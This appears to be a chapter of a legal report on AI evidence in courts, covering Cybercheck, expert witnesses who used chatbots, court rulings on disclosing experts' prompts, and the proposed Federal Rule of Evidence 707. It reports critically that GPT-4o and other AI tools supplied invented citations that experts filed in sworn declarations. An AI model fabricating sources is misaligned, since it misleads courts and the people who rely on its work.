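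FindLaw's *State of Ohio v. Javion D. Rankin* records that a week later the same court reversed a trial judge's exclusion of a report because the judge had tried to reproduce it on Google. Judges may not do outside research, even when the research is sensible. The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool* reports that a New York judge did bar Cybercheck because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable.

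| Defendant | What happened to the Cybercheck evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adarus Black and Salah Mahdi, Ohio | Admitted without a defence challenge | Convicted of murder in separate trials and lost their appeals |
| Phillip Mendoza, Ohio | Withdrawn before the *Daubert* hearing | Pleaded guilty in August 2024 and must serve at least 15 years |
| Javion Rankin, Demonte Carr and Demetrius Carr, Ohio | Excluded, then the exclusion reversed | Cases returned to the trial courts in September 2024 |
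| Sergio Cerna, Texas | Withdrawn halfway through a *Daubert* hearing | Convicted in March 2024 and sentenced to life |
| Defendant in Boulder, Colorado | Prosecutors had planned to use it | Charges dropped |
| Edward Holley, New York | Cited in the 2023 criminal complaint | Acquitted in March 2026 |

In Cerna's case, the report linked him to a wireless printer near where police found the victim's body, but by the time of the hearing nobody could find the printer. Jurors convicted him without the report. He had threatened the victim in text messages.

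State police arrested Holley in 2023 for the 2003 murder of Megan McDonald, his former girlfriend, citing what they called new "cyber DNA" evidence, according to News 12. Gomez (2024) reported in *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* that a state police investigator and Mosher both knew local prosecutors had concerns about the evidence. The jury at Holley's second trial deliberated for 13 days. Nandy (2026) reported in *Not guilty verdict* that some jurors thought he might have killed McDonald but found the physical evidence lacking.

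The company kept looking for customers. Police1's *Leverage ‘CyberDNA’ to identify and geolocate suspects, OSINT to advance tough investigations*, a promotional article published after December 2024, presents Cybercheck as a way to fill the gap left when Google stopped storing users' location histories centrally.

### A test that police could still run

DNA software and Cybercheck both have secret code and a developer who vouches for the results in court. The important differences are in what other people can check.

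| | DNA mixture software | Cybercheck |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with known answers | Thousands of mixtures, many tested by developers or laboratories that use the software | Mosher's testimony about 2,900 searches |
| Data kept | The peaks, which another laboratory or program can analyse again | Only what appears in the report |
| Repeated runs | Similar results, with small differences from random sampling | The same findings for two dates 18 days apart in Mendoza's case |
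| Access for outsiders | Rival developers, NIST and, in Pickett's case, a defence expert with the code | An offer to watch the software with Mosher |

The dispute over Hillary's fingernail sample was possible because the laboratory results had been kept, so the developers of STRmix and TrueAllele could both analyze them. Nobody can check a Cybercheck report this way. If the public sources have changed since the search, even the company cannot reconstruct what its system found.

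A police department could test Cybercheck without seeing any code or records. It could recruit 100 volunteers who agree to log their movements, then ask the company whether each was at a particular address on two dates, without revealing that the volunteer was there on only one of them. At $309 a search, the test would cost about $62,000, roughly twice what Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation agreed to pay for its trial contract. If Cybercheck placed volunteers at the address as often when they were elsewhere as when they were there, its reports would be worthless as evidence. Wired found little sign that any agency had asked for this kind of proof before using the tool in a murder case.

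## Expert witnesses who used chatbots

Adam Mosher testified about a system he had built, but other experts have given courts conclusions that came partly from a general-purpose chatbot they had not built and could not explain. A proposed US rule would cover AI evidence that no expert vouches for. In these cases a qualified expert did vouch for it, and the other side had to find out how much of the work was the expert's own.

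### A damages figure checked with Copilot

Michael Weber, of Saratoga County, New York, left his son Owen a trust that came to include a house on Cat Island in the Bahamas. Weber's sister Susan, the trustee, kept the house until January 2022, then sold it for $485,000. Owen argued that she should have sold it years earlier and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by assuming a sale in 2004 that left $250,000 to invest in a Vanguard index fund.

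Ranson had cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. At the hearing he could not recall what he had asked it, say what sources it had used or explain how it worked. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), Judge Jonathan Schopf describes asking Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 in the fund would have grown to between the end of 2004 and January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The first differed from Ranson's figure.

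Schopf thought that any variation cast doubt on Copilot's reliability. But the three answers differ by only about 0.3%, and they could have agreed exactly and still been wrong. All three imply growth of roughly 8.65% a year, which anyone could check against the fund's published returns in a spreadsheet.

The value of the cross-check depends on what Ranson asked Copilot, which he could not remember. If he asked it to calculate the figure, a matching answer would be some evidence that his arithmetic was right. If he gave it his own figure and asked whether it was correct, Copilot might have been almost as likely to confirm a wrong number as a right one. Its agreement would then have had a likelihood ratio close to 1, like Cybercheck's identical reports on two dates.

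Ranson insisted that experts in his field generally accept such tools, but he could not name a publication to support this. Schopf contrasted this with *Wakefield*, in which New York's courts accepted TrueAllele only after a hearing where experts explained the mathematics and cited peer-reviewed articles. Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that such evidence should undergo a *Frye* hearing.

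The ruling on AI did not change the outcome. Schopf had already rejected Ranson's figures because Ranson calculated them from a date more than three years before the trust owned the house, ignored the proceeds of the actual sale and skipped the analysis he called the industry standard. Schopf had also found that Owen had not proved any breach of duty by his aunt. Schopf's court is a county court that handles estates, and its rulings do not bind other courts.

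Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, objects to a special disclosure duty for AI. An expert who computes returns in a spreadsheet should already hand it over so that the other side can check the assumptions, and the same goes for a chatbot query. Goldman thinks a reminder to "show their work" would have been enough. The principle seems right, but an expert would have to keep the chatbot's answers as well as the prompts, because Schopf got three totals from one question, while a spreadsheet gives the same total whenever it is reopened.

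### Invented sources in a sworn declaration

Minnesota restricts deepfakes meant to injure a political candidate or influence an election. When Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson challenged the law on free speech grounds, the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, filed a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who directs the university's Social Media Lab. The declaration, which Hancock signed under penalty of perjury, cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

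According to the law firm Dechert (2024), Hancock had written bullet points and asked GPT-4o to turn them into paragraphs. He had left "[cite]" in places as a reminder to add references, and the model supplied made-up ones.

In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's declaration and refused to consider a corrected version. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude*, she accepted that the errors were innocent and that Hancock was qualified. Hancock stood by every point he had made, including those with fake sources, but Provinzino wrote that even if the points were accurate, the fake citations had destroyed his credibility with her. She admitted a declaration from the state's other expert, Jevin West, which also covered deepfakes.

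The decision was about trust in a witness, and judges apply the rules on experts less strictly at early hearings like this one. Still, the reasoning makes sense beyond that setting. A judge cannot check every claim in a declaration and relies on the expert to have done so. An invented article is strong evidence that nobody opened the source, which is a reason to doubt that the other claims were checked. Hancock told the court that he normally runs the citations in his academic articles through reference software but had not done so for the declaration.

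Provinzino did not fault him for using AI in research, but she suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI to draft a declaration and how they verified the result. Such questions won't help if the lawyer introduced the errors. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) describes a case in western Washington in which a lawyer eventually conceded that she had helped prepare expert reports and that two AI tools had produced the false citations. She said she had not understood how to use the tools. The judge held that the citations made the expert's opinions inherently unreliable under Rule 702.

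Courts sometimes accept testimony from experts who used chatbots. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* reports that a federal court in New York allowed testimony from an expert who had used ChatGPT to confirm a safer product design. Ranson had also used a chatbot for confirmation, but his own calculations were poor, so his testimony had little other support once Schopf set Copilot aside.

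### Asking for a report that clears the client

In January 2020 a gas leak at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston caused an explosion that killed three people and damaged hundreds of homes. Residents sued 3M and others, alleging that 3M had not properly serviced the factory's gas detectors. 3M hired an engineer, Josh Autenrieth, to write an independent report. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) puts the fee at $475 an hour and $90,000 in total for 30 pages, which is about 190 hours of work.

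The day before Autenrieth's deposition (questioning under oath before a trial), the residents' lawyers received 14,000 pages of documents. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026), one of the lawyers, Will Moye, used the chatbot Claude to help scan the pages and found a five-page "Citation Overlay" that looked AI-generated. The deposition stopped for three hours while Autenrieth gathered about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history, which no judge had ordered him to hand over.

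The chat history included a request for an "exceptional expert witness report" and an instruction to "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding", according to 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*. Autenrieth had also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked ChatGPT what he was looking at. The residents' lawyers, who were on the opposing side, claimed that ChatGPT wrote more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, and raised that figure to 90% at trial.

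The jury awarded $61.5 million and assigned 3M 30% of the fault. It is tempting to credit the chat history, but other juries had already reached very different verdicts about the same explosion:

- In November 2025 a jury awarded $118 million to seven victims, as Jones (2025), in *Jury awarded $118 million in damages to 7 victims*, reported. The Moye Law Firm, which represented them, says the jury put 49% of the fault on 3M.
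- In May 2026 another jury found that Watson Grinding alone was to blame, according to Casady (2026), in *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial*.

Both verdicts came before Autenrieth's deposition in June 2026, so 3M did worse after the chat history came out than it had in May, but better than it had the previous November. Because the plaintiffs, jurors and evidence differed each time, nobody can say how much the prompts added to the 30%.

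### What an expert has to hand over

Autenrieth's case was in a Texas state court. In federal courts, Rule 26 of the civil procedure rules governs discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant material. An expert who will testify must disclose every opinion with its basis and reasons, and the "facts or data considered" in forming it. Since 2010 the rule has protected drafts of the report, in any form, and most communication between the expert and the lawyers. The drafters of the 2010 change thought that the earlier, more open rule had raised costs and led lawyers and experts to hide these conversations.

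Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026) explains that judges read "considered" broadly, to cover anything with factual content that the expert read, even if the expert did not rely on it. A chatbot's summary of the evidence would usually count. A paragraph that a chatbot drafted from the expert's own conclusions could be a protected draft, since experts do not have to type their own reports and lawyers sometimes write up an expert's views.

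Judges then ask whether the expert did the analysis. Some require "substantial participation", and an older Illinois ruling held that an expert who merely signs an opinion written entirely by somebody else has not prepared a report. Hancock would probably pass this test because he wrote his own bullet points, while an expert who asked a chatbot for a conclusion and signed the result would probably fail. It is hard to judge an expert who already had a view and let a chatbot find the arguments for it.

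### The sieve in the Shell case

The most important ruling so far on experts' prompts came in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, a Connecticut case. The foundation (CLF), an environmental group, says that Shell and others failed to prepare a fuel terminal in New Haven for rising seas and stronger storms. Its expert, the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes, had to work out from Shell's internal documents what the company knew and when. Her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used GPT-4o to filter the documents. Oreskes called the AI a "sieve" and said that she read every document it selected and that no part of her report came from it.

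Shell asked for the prompts. CLF replied that there were none, only search terms, which it had already handed over. On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to disclose any prompts or queries that Oreskes or her team had used. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. An expert's method is open to discovery, and Oreskes's method included choosing which documents to work with. The two sides had agreed not to seek each other's expert notes, drafts or communications, but Farrish did not find it clear enough that prompts counted as notes. He also had reason to doubt CLF's claim that there were no prompts, because Kaurov had used the word in a sworn declaration.

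CLF objected, and the district judge, Vernon Oliver, suspended the order in June while he considered the objection. According to Mondaq's *Court Orders Disclosure Of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts*, CLF argued that Farrish had applied the general standard of relevance instead of the narrower rule on expert disclosure, that Shell had never served a formal request, and that the agreement on notes covered this kind of research material. Shell answered that "AI is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules" (Kim, 2026, *Shell Says Enviro Group Can't Delay Handing Over AI Prompts*).

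On November 20 Oliver rejected all of CLF's objections. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), he added a second ground for the order. He reasoned that prompts that determine which documents an expert reviews are part of the basis of her opinions, so Rule 26 requires her to disclose them with her report. CLF has until December 18 to comply.

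Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026) points out that CLF's comparison with search terms is weak on technical grounds. A keyword search returns every document that contains the word. GPT-4o interprets an instruction and judges which documents fit, so the wording of the instruction can change the result. "Find documents about sea level" and "find documents showing that Shell knew about sea level" could return different documents, and a historian's account of what a company knew depends heavily on which documents she reads.

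But the order may yield very little. Kaurov has said that he did not keep a complete log of prompts and outputs. If a careful search finds nothing more, CLF only has to say so in a signed response, and it risks sanctions if that proves untrue.

Shell could also test the sieve without the prompts. It holds all the documents, so with a list of those the AI selected, it could have people read a random sample of the rest. Suppose GPT-4o picked 2,000 documents out of 100,000, and 1,500 of these were relevant. If reviewers then found 5 relevant documents in a sample of 500 from the remaining 98,000, the sieve would have missed about 980, and its sensitivity would be about 60%. Because the sample is small, the true number missed could be several hundred higher or lower. Lawyers already use this method to check software that sorts documents in lawsuits. Reading the sample would also show whether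 the missed documents tended to help Shell, which matters most to the company.

### A ruling that protects prompts

Two months before Oliver's decision, a federal judge in Nevada ruled the other way on prompts. In *Villanueva v. Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department*, a man sued over his treatment in jail, and his expert, Tom Melton, admitted at his deposition that he had used a chatbot for research and drafting. A magistrate judge ordered him to produce the whole 40-page log, but Judge Anne Traum reversed most of that order on September 29, 2026, as Mayer Brown's *Federal Court Splits On Disclosure Of Expert Witness AI Prompts* (2026) explains.

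| Material in Melton's log | Must he produce it? | Traum's reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI summaries of earlier court cases | Yes | He consulted them in forming his opinions |
| Prompts and questions | No | A question is not a fact or data, and it reveals his thinking |
| Outline of likely deposition questions | No | He used it to prepare to testify, not to form his opinions |
| Text for the report | No | It was a draft |

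Traum noted that the log was the only place where the other side could look for invented cases that Melton might have relied on. That is a good reason to release the summaries, but it is less clear that they can be separated from the prompts. Without the prompt, a reader who sees a summary of five cases favouring one side cannot tell whether the law favours that side or Melton asked for cases that do.

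The two rulings are partly compatible, since Kaurov's prompts determined what evidence Oreskes saw, while many of Melton's helped him write. They still differ on whether a prompt is more like a private thought or a step in a method. Neither binds other courts, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that only a handful of courts had considered the question by late October.

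Under Traum's approach, the most damaging line in Autenrieth's chat history might well have stayed private in the Houston case, because it was an instruction. The residents' lawyers could have argued that he had not participated enough in the report for its drafts to be protected, but they would have had to win that argument without seeing the evidence for it.

Some litigants now try to settle the matter by agreement. In another Connecticut case, an order the parties negotiated in November 2026 protects prompts, outputs and logs, including experts'. Duane Morris' *Protecting AI Work Product Without Blocking Expert Discovery* (2026) notes that the order does not change the disclosures Rule 26 requires of experts. Sixteen days later, Oliver held that those disclosures include prompts that select an expert's documents, so the protection may be narrower than the parties expected.

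If experts have to disclose their prompts, the other side can cross-examine them on theories they explored and dropped, which could discourage honest exploration. Experts might also switch off their chat history. If prompts stay private, an expert can steer a chatbot towards a conclusion and present the result as independent analysis. Requiring experts to keep their logs and having a judge read disputed parts privately would reduce both problems, but it would take up judges' time.

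### New South Wales asks for permission first

Since February 2025, the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, has required experts to get its permission before using generative AI to draft or prepare the content of a report. Under its practice note SC Gen 23, an expert seeking permission must identify the program and version, explain the benefit of using the program and list the documents they intend to give it. If the court agrees, the expert must state in the report which parts drew on AI, keep records of how they used it, such as the prompts, and attach those records.

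Under that rule, Ranson would have had a record of what he asked Copilot, and the dispute over Melton's log probably would not have arisen. The rule less clearly covers Oreskes's sieve, which selected what she read but wrote none of her report. It also covers harmless uses, such as an expert asking a chatbot to tidy a paragraph the expert wrote, and a court may have to consider an application for each one.

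Enforcement depends mostly on experts' honesty. Opposing lawyers caught Autenrieth because of five stray pages. When Apple tried to show that an opposing expert had used AI by pointing to the number of em dashes in her report, the judge called the evidence "unimpressive". Watermarks, which Google already puts in text from its Gemini app and Anthropic has announced for future Claude models, may make detection easier. But a watermark only indicates that a particular model probably produced the text, not whether the expert used it to polish her own analysis or had no analysis of her own.

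### What a chat log can reveal

An expert's chatbot log can show that the expert reached a conclusion before doing the analysis, as Autenrieth's instruction about 0% fault suggests. National Law Review's *AI in Expert Witness Testimony* describes prompts as a time-stamped record of what an expert was looking for. Hired experts have always faced pressure to favour whoever pays them. A federal court would usually protect a lawyer's email asking for a helpful report, but typing the same request into a chatbot may leave a record that the other side can obtain.

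Logs also show the answers that an expert threw away. Suppose a chatbot blames a company in four out of five attempts. An expert who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one answer that clears the company, and can paste that one into the report. Readers of the report would see one confident argument and would need the log to learn that most attempts went the other way. However, nothing stops an expert from keeping attempts out of the log by using a second account.

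Even a complete log does not establish whether the conclusion is true. An expert can ask a neutral question, report the only answer the chatbot gives and still be wrong, as Schopf's three Copilot figures may all have been. A leading question can also produce a correct answer. The jury that cleared 3M in May 2026 assigned it exactly the share of fault that Autenrieth had asked ChatGPT to justify, though juries can be wrong. Determining whether 3M's gas detectors contributed to the explosion requires examining the equipment, the service records and the evidence of the leak.

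## The proposed US rule for AI evidence offered without an expert

Opposing lawyers could question Ranson about Copilot and Autenrieth about ChatGPT because both men were witnesses. When a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert, the other side has nobody to question, and US federal courts may also apply an easier test for admitting it. The committee that drafts the Federal Rules of Evidence has been studying this problem since 2023. Its proposed Rule 707 would hold such conclusions to the standard for expert testimony. The committee published a first draft in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026, but may now abandon the project.

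### Two tests for the same conclusion

Suppose a prosecutor wants a jury to hear that face recognition software matched a robber on a security video to the defendant. If an expert on face comparison presents the match, Rule 702 requires the judge to find it more likely than not that the method is reliable and that the expert applied it reliably to this video.

If the witness is a police officer who only ran the software, the judge may treat the match as a question of authenticity, which is whether an item is what the party offering it claims. Rule 901(b)(9), which covers the output of a process or system, requires evidence that the system "produces an accurate result", but only enough for a reasonable jury to believe it. A judge who thinks there is a 30% chance that the software works on blurred night-time video would have to exclude the match under Rule 702, but could admit it under Rule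 901(b)(9) because a juror could reasonably believe an officer who says that the software usually works.

The prosecutor may not even need the officer, since Rule 902(13) allows computer output to be authenticated with a written certificate. The rule against hearsay, which keeps out many statements made outside court, probably does not help the defendant either. Furman, the judge who chairs the committee, explains that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

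Proving that a printout is authentic also doesn't show that its result is correct. It can be a genuine record of the software's output even if the software matched the wrong person. The committee is working on deepfakes separately because the doubt there is whether the item is genuine.

A memorandum by Daniel Capra, reporter to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), includes a lawyers' article about *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a patent case in Delaware. The judge found a damages expert's opinion unreliable, partly because the expert could not explain how a commercial tool had scored the importance of patents. If an employee who had merely downloaded the scores had presented them, the judge could have applied the easier test. Capra thinks it obvious that a party should have to prove an AI tool reliable whether or not an expert testifies.

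The committee decided not to add the proposed rule to Rule 702. It had just amended Rule 702 in 2023, and a subdivision about machines would have been unusually specific in a rule that covers every kind of expert.

### Three cases

Capra's memorandum begins with three recent rulings. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman called Karen suspected that someone was taking her mail. She mailed an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her brother, and it arrived. She then mailed one to her own home and tracked it to Gafford's address. Gafford was convicted of delaying and embezzling mail, and argued on appeal that Karen could not explain how an AirTag works. The appeals court held that her testimony was enough under Rule 901(b)(9).

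Capra calls this the kind of case that can happen without a rule, and says Karen's evidence was sufficient only because the standard was low. He is right that her single test proved little by itself, because one success would not be very surprising even if the device were right only one time in ten. But AirTags are an everyday product, and prosecutors could presumably have found better evidence of their accuracy if a judge had asked for it. The jury is unlikely to have been misled.

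In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug trafficking case in New York, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had captured while investigating SkyECC, an encrypted messaging service. The defence said that the police had used several programs, probably including AI, to decrypt and organise the messages, and that someone had modified the files several times before the defence received them. The prosecutors' only evidence of how the files were produced was a certificate stating that they came from a European "electronic storage medium". The prosecutors said they had no technical knowledge of how the police had captured or decrypted the data. The judge refused to admit the records without further evidence of their accuracy.

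Opponents of Rule 707 could cite *Gogic* to show that judges can already exclude unexplained output. Capra replies that no federal rule requires all evidence to be reliable, so the judge may have stretched the law by treating a question of reliability as one of authenticity. Another judge might have accepted the certificate. The appeals court in *Gafford* applied the same provision and was satisfied with a single test by an amateur.

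In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued over his arrest and jailing in the St. Louis area, which he said rested largely on a false face recognition match. The software had searched a database made up mostly of people of colour who had received traffic tickets. If the real culprit was not in the database, any match the search returned would have been wrong. The judge let the man pursue a claim that the police had failed to train officers to use the software, but did not rule on whether a jury could hear about the match. Rule 707 covers evidence at trial, so it would not have prevented the arrest.

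None of the three is a clear example of a jury hearing an AI system's expert-like conclusion with nobody qualified to defend it. That supports the argument that the problem is still hypothetical. But published rulings are a poor measure of how common it is, since a judge usually rules only when a lawyer objects. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told the committee that prosecutors often have police officers testify that they used a tool as they were trained to, although the officers do not know how it works. The ACLU gave no count in the part of its comment that Capra summarises, and producing one would require a sample of trial transcripts.

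### The first draft and the redraft

The first draft required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's requirements if the same conclusion would fall under that rule when given by a witness. It exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and scales.

The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many objected that almost everything is "machine-generated", including emails, and several found "simple" too vague. Others disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert. Capra prepared three versions of a new draft:

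- An expert must show the judge that the system is reliable.
- An expert must ordinarily do so, but the judge may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.
- An expert must satisfy the judge and also testify at trial.

The last version would have made the new rule almost pointless, because Rule 702 already covers evidence that an expert presents. Committee members preferred the middle version.

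| | First draft, August 2025 | Redraft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" | Product of artificial intelligence |
| Definition | None | Taken from a 2020 federal law on AI |
| Expert | Not required by the text | Ordinarily required to show reliability |
| Notice to the other side | Mentioned only in the explanatory note | Required by the text |
| Exemptions | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a judge may accept without proof |
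| Questions for the judge in the note | 2 | 5 |

The last exemption refers to judicial notice, in which a judge accepts a fact that nobody can reasonably dispute. Courts already do this with distances from Google Maps. The exemption was in the note to the first draft, and the redraft moves it into the rule.

The most important change is the expert requirement. In November 2025, the committee had already added a warning to the first draft's note that reliability would be difficult, and sometimes impossible, to prove without an expert. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that speaks for companies and their defense lawyers, objected that a note cannot control the text of a rule. The redraft largely meets that objection by putting the presumption in the text.

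The expert might not have to appear before the jury. Andrea Roth, an evidence scholar at Berkeley who advised the committee, pointed out that the text refers to "providing" an expert, and that experts can already give their conclusions in a written statement in *Daubert* hearings.

### What the judge would ask

The redraft's note lists five subjects for the judge to consider. The first is the inputs, particularly whether the training data represent the population in the case. In *Gatlin*, the judge would also have had to consider whom the database left out. The note warns about "function creep", the use of a system for something its makers did not intend. The use of COMPAS in sentencing is an example.

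The second question is whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to those of the case. This requirement would exclude some output from good software, like the STRmix result that Judge Catena kept out of Hillary's trial.

The other three subjects are new in the redraft. One is what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Cybercheck would do badly on this subject because it kept only what appeared in its reports. Joseph Zaki, a lawyer who supports the rule, had asked the committee to go further and let judges ask for the exact model version and for records that would reveal missing or altered inputs. The model version matters because a vendor may replace a model between the investigation and the trial, and a test of the new one would not show how the old one performed.

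Next, the judge would consider whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined the system, and whether they and the opposing party can access it, for example through research licences. Without such access, a vendor that sells only to police can decide who tests its product. The ACLU added that the documents describing a tool often come from the company that sells it, or from someone else who wants to stay on good terms with the government.

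Finally, the judge would ask whether the opposing party has enough information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose. The draft has no rule on trade secrets, so a court would still have to decide, as the New Jersey judges did with TrueAllele, whether "sufficient information" includes the source code.

The five subjects all concern whether the method is sound, and none deals with the base rate. Face recognition software could pass all five, and a match from a very large database would still most likely be the wrong person. A judge could perhaps address this under the requirement that the output reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts of the case, but the note does not mention it.

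### Testing instead of explaining

Modern AI systems learn patterns from data, and often nobody can explain how a system arrived at a particular answer. According to the redraft's note, a judge should usually exclude output from a process nobody can explain. But a party can overcome this problem by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by proving that it makes few errors, for example through validation studies.

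Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue for a stricter approach in a 2024 law review article that Capra excerpts. They say that under *Daubert* a judge must assess the method and not just the results. With a neural network, the judge learns that the system found a match but cannot learn how. They describe two programs that gave right answers for reasons unrelated to the animals in the pictures. One learned to pick out pictures of horses by a copyright tag that appeared only on those pictures, and the other told huskies from wolves by the presence of snow.

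Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, whose 2025 article is also in the memorandum, think that good independent testing can make up for a missing explanation. They borrow a question from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather fly in an experimental aircraft that has never flown but has a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or in one that has safely completed 100 flights but has no guaranteed explanation.

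Most people would choose the second aircraft, and the committee's preference for testing seems right for evidence too. An explanation can be clear and convincing without being true, and GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did little to stop radiologists from following its wrong diagnoses. But it takes many tests to show that a system is reliable. After 100 flights without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and ruling out a rate above 0.3% would take about 1,000 accident-free flights. A court would need to know how many tests a vendor ran as well as how many the system passed.

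Testing can still expose the horse program's flaw. The program would score well on more pictures from the same collection, but it would fail on photographs from another source, which have no tag. A validation study in "similar circumstances" therefore has to use material that resembles the evidence in the case and comes from a different source than the training data.

Feigenson and Carney found no published tests of generative AI models that would satisfy *Daubert*, partly because outsiders often cannot test proprietary code. In practice, outsiders first need the access on the committee's list, since without it there may be no independent tests to rely on. The committee also set no maximum error rate, so one judge could read "low rate of error" as one mistake in twenty and another as one in a thousand.

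### No witness to cross-examine

Jurors usually learn the weaknesses of a human expert's testimony from cross-examination. Under the redraft, a party could use an expert's written statement to satisfy the judge and then present the AI output to jurors without an expert there to cross-examine.

The drafters suggest that the other side could instead call its own expert, introduce reports and data, or show that the system had previously given inconsistent answers. This last option might work quite well where the opponent can run the system. A lawyer could change one fact and see whether the conclusion changes, much as a good cross-examiner does with a witness. Mendoza's lawyer got the same effect by accident when Cybercheck produced identical findings for two dates. But this option requires access to the system, which the redraft treats as a factor for the judge to consider rather than a condition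 of admission.

In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, Lawyers for Civil Justice urged the committee to discuss whether evidence the judge admits can be properly tested at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Having an expert testify would solve this only if the expert understood the system. Mosher built Cybercheck, yet cross-examining him did not reveal how it calculated its accuracy figures.

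The committee's note recommends that judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. John Siffert, a committee member, wrote with two colleagues that judges would be free to say more, for instance that jurors should look for corroboration or treat the evidence with caution.

The first draft's note would have told jurors not to assume that the evidence was reliable "or unreliable", but the redraft drops the last two words. The earlier wording seems better, because a warning against automation bias alone may encourage under-reliance. A general warning may also do little, since the mock jurors in the malpractice experiment responded to a specific error rate. The proposed warning doesn't include an error rate, although a party that has proved a low one to the judge will have that figure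 to give jurors.

### The case for the rule

Supporters argue mainly that the current rules reward a party for leaving the expert out. Roth told the committee that a judge today could admit an analytical conclusion through a lay witness with no Rule 702 scrutiny, and called this untenable. Her example was Cellebrite, whose tools police use to extract data from phones. Copying a phone's messages involves no analytical conclusion, but using software to work out which of the owner's contacts is the important one does.

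Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, made the same distinction and said defenders already see such evidence. Furman reported that the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association also said the problem exists today, especially in criminal cases.

The ACLU wanted the committee to go further and always require an expert, because a lay witness does not know whether the system is reliable and a court cannot question a document. This argument is strong when applied to tools like Cybercheck, for which the vendor's claims were almost the only evidence of reliability. It is weaker for a system that several independent laboratories have tested, because their published results may be more informative than one person's testimony.

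Some former judges think the rule would be easy to use. John Facciola, a former magistrate judge, said that applying Rule 702 is second nature to federal judges. Paul Grimm, also a former federal judge, and the AI scholar Maura Grossman expected judges to resolve most disputes through early disclosure and ordinary pretrial motions, without a full hearing each time. The American College of Trial Lawyers also endorsed the proposal because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

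### The case against it

The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the first draft, which the committee approved 8–1 in May 2025. A year later, its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that the department would prefer no Rule 707 at all. She said that courts had not yet seen litigants offer AI evidence without an expert. She also argued that judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. And many technologies that courts use every day combine AI with other software, so the rule might force prosecutors to defend tools that nobody had questioned before.

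Under Rule 611, a careful judge can solve the problem by asking for an expert. But the rule leaves that to each judge's discretion, and a defendant whose judge doesn't ask for one has little basis for challenging the decision. Rule 707 would impose the same requirement in every federal trial.

The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that the first draft could impose higher standards on evidence that courts routinely admit, such as geolocation data and surveillance footage, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Capra responds to such objections by saying that the rule covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. This answers the objection about footage, since a dashboard camera's recording of a crash is not an opinion. But the objection about geolocation data has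 merit, because Capra's first example of evidence that needs the rule is the location of an AirTag.

Other critics worried that experts who can explain complex AI systems are expensive, creating an "uneven playing field" between rich and poor litigants. The party offering the evidence would bear this cost. In criminal trials that is usually the government, which can afford it, but in civil trials it may be an injured person suing a large company. This probably explains why prosecutors and plaintiffs' lawyers, who seldom agree, both opposed the draft. In some civil cases, the added cost may be lower than it looks. The committee's example was an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis, and a patient bringing that claim would normally need a medical expert anyway.

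Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, opposed the first draft for nearly the opposite reason. Its *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) applauds the committee's goals but argues that the text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Its formal comment (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) also criticised the undefined word "machine", citing legal and general dictionaries. Capra said it was a common misconception that the rule would let in more AI evidence, since the rule adds a requirement and removes none. He is right about the law, but a rule that describes how to admit AI output without an expert might prompt lawyers to try it. The redraft's presumption in favour of an expert reduces that risk.

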